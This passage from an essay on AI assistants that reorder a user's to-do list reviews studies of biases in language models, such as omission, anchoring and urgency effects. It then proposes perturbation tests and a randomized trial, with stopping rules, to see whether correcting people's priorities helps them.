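The remaining objection is paternalism. Their safeguards against it are choice, stated reasons and the right to overrule, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. They don't discuss how present bias could lead Ruth to switch from the coach to the concierge on the morning she had wanted to be challenged, just as it could lead her to turn off prompts. She would therefore have to say in advance whether such a switch should take effect at once.

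### The ranker's own biases

A language model that corrects Ruth's order may introduce biases of its own. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people. According to the preprint, the first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. A second study with 490 people found the same bias. Unlike people, every model in that study except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

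An assistant with omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, could give Ruth different advice depending on how her software works. If her application went to the funder automatically unless she withdrew it, the assistant would advise her not to withdraw it. If the application went in only when she pressed "submit", it would advise her not to press the button.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each written in two versions like these. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended inaction in both versions of 6% of the dilemmas, the lowest share, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 55%, the highest. In all three model families compared, the larger model had less omission bias. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also recommended acting in both versions 23% of the time, more than any other model, so its low omission rate partly reflects the opposite bias. Asking models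 to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but also increased the bias towards action. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary decisions.

Newer models' biases can differ from people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on six biases. Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in people. An irrelevant number pulled the models' answers towards it by about 16% of the scale. Describing a choice in terms of gains or losses moved their answers by about 34% of the scale in the opposite direction from people's. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any of the biases. The results for the other four are uncertain because each bias had only five test questions.

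If the assistant reads that Ruth expects the application to take six hours, it may anchor on her estimate and keep its own too close to it. Conversation may also worsen the planning fallacy. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight older models with and without a biased user message before the question. The planning fallacy was the only bias that such a message increased in all eight, whichever bias the message expressed. This is another reason to take durations from Ruth's record and not from a model's guess after a chat with her.

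The ranker may also have an urgency bias. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, a 2026 study of negotiating models, found that a repeated reminder to "act with urgency" changed the models' behaviour more than a numeric countdown did. Nobody appears to have tested this on to-do lists, but an email that says "urgent" three times could outrank one that states an earlier deadline once.

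Some biases affect the whole list. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that people and chatbots are both far more likely to suggest doing more than cutting back. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which AI models giving financial advice consistently favoured safe options such as savings accounts, although only 20% of users had asked about saving. A ranker with that tendency might rank Ruth's certain $200 above a one in ten chance of $20,000.

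A developer can look for these biases by changing one detail at a time:

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| List the tasks in a different order, or relabel "Task 1" as "(A)" | Nothing |
| Add "URGENT" to an email without changing its deadline or consequences | Nothing |
| Ask what Ruth should drop instead of what she should do | The same tasks come last |
| Remove Ruth's own time estimate | The assistant's estimate stays about the same |
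| Add that a late report will freeze the project account | The report moves up |

The first change is worth testing because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to this kind of relabelling. The last change catches a ranker that passes the other tests by ignoring its input. The developer should run these tests on the model the assistant uses, and again after each update, because stronger models have come out since these studies. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good advice. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, so choosing which biases to remove from a model is an ethical decision as well as a technical one.

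### A trial that could settle whether correction helps

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares correcting people's priorities with leaving them alone over months of ordinary life. Lieder's to-do list experiments used projects whose values the researchers had set. A trial of people's own goals could randomly assign them to four groups:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Plain list | Tasks in alphabetical order, with deadlines |
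| Copied order | The order the system predicts they would choose |
| Estimates | The copied order, with durations based on their past work |
| Correction | The same as the estimates group, plus a new order when the detector flags theirs, with the reason and an undo button |

The comparison between the corrected order and the time estimates matters most, because it separates the benefit of a new order from the benefit of knowing how long the work will take. The copied order is what a company would get by default.

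Before the assignment, people would list their goals in their own words and rate them on two different days. The researchers would use those ratings throughout, because the assistant might change what people value. People could still add or abandon goals, and the researchers would report the results with and without those changes.

The main outcome would be the share of the initial goal value for which people finished the work on time, supported where possible by evidence such as a submission receipt. The researchers would also record regret, later endorsement, defeated corrections, well-being, and broken promises to other people. If a correction gets Ruth's application done by leaving her colleagues waiting, a measure based only on her own goals may miss the harm to them.

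Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome, that is roughly a rise from 50% to 65%, which is a lot to expect from reordering a list. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about nine times as many people, or 3,400 per group. A company with millions of users could manage this. A smaller team could instead have the software choose at random, on each flagged morning, whether to say nothing, show an estimate or correct the order. The team would then compare each person's mornings with one another, although this suits daily outcomes better than goals that take months.

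A twelve-week test would allow time for several real deadlines to pass and the novelty to fade. Two more weeks without the assistant would show whether people had become better or worse at prioritizing their own work, which the Behavioural Insights Team's brief experiments could hardly show.

About 10% of Akbulut's participants left between the first and fifth days, and a longer trial would lose more. People who dislike being corrected may leave first, which would make correction look better than it is. Researchers should follow up with everyone they assigned, including those who stop using the assistant.

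The trial would also need rules for stopping. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main study. A similar pilot would let researchers read the corrections before thousands of people received them. In the main trial, anyone who defeated more than half of their last 20 corrections would get questions instead of corrections. If a correction led someone to miss a rent payment or a medical appointment, the researchers would suspend corrections for that kind of task until they understood why.

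Harm to mental health is harder to detect because some people get worse in any trial. Luettgau and colleagues used short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, and about 6–8% of people got worse in every group, including the one that had only discussed hobbies. With 380 people per group, researchers should expect about 27 such cases in each group even if the assistant does no harm. An independent board could pause the trial if the correction group had 40 cases and the plain-list group had 27. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty at a single check, so the board would sometimes pause a harmless trial, which is an acceptable risk.

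The researchers should write down in advance what each result would mean. If people in the correction group finish more of what they value than those in the estimates group, and override few corrections, that would justify reordering people's lists. If the two groups do equally well, assistants should show the estimates and leave the order alone, since reordering would risk false corrections for no benefit. If correction helps people finish more but leaves them with more regret, or less able to plan without the assistant, the trial can measure the trade-off but can't determine which side matters more, so the person using the assistant should decide.
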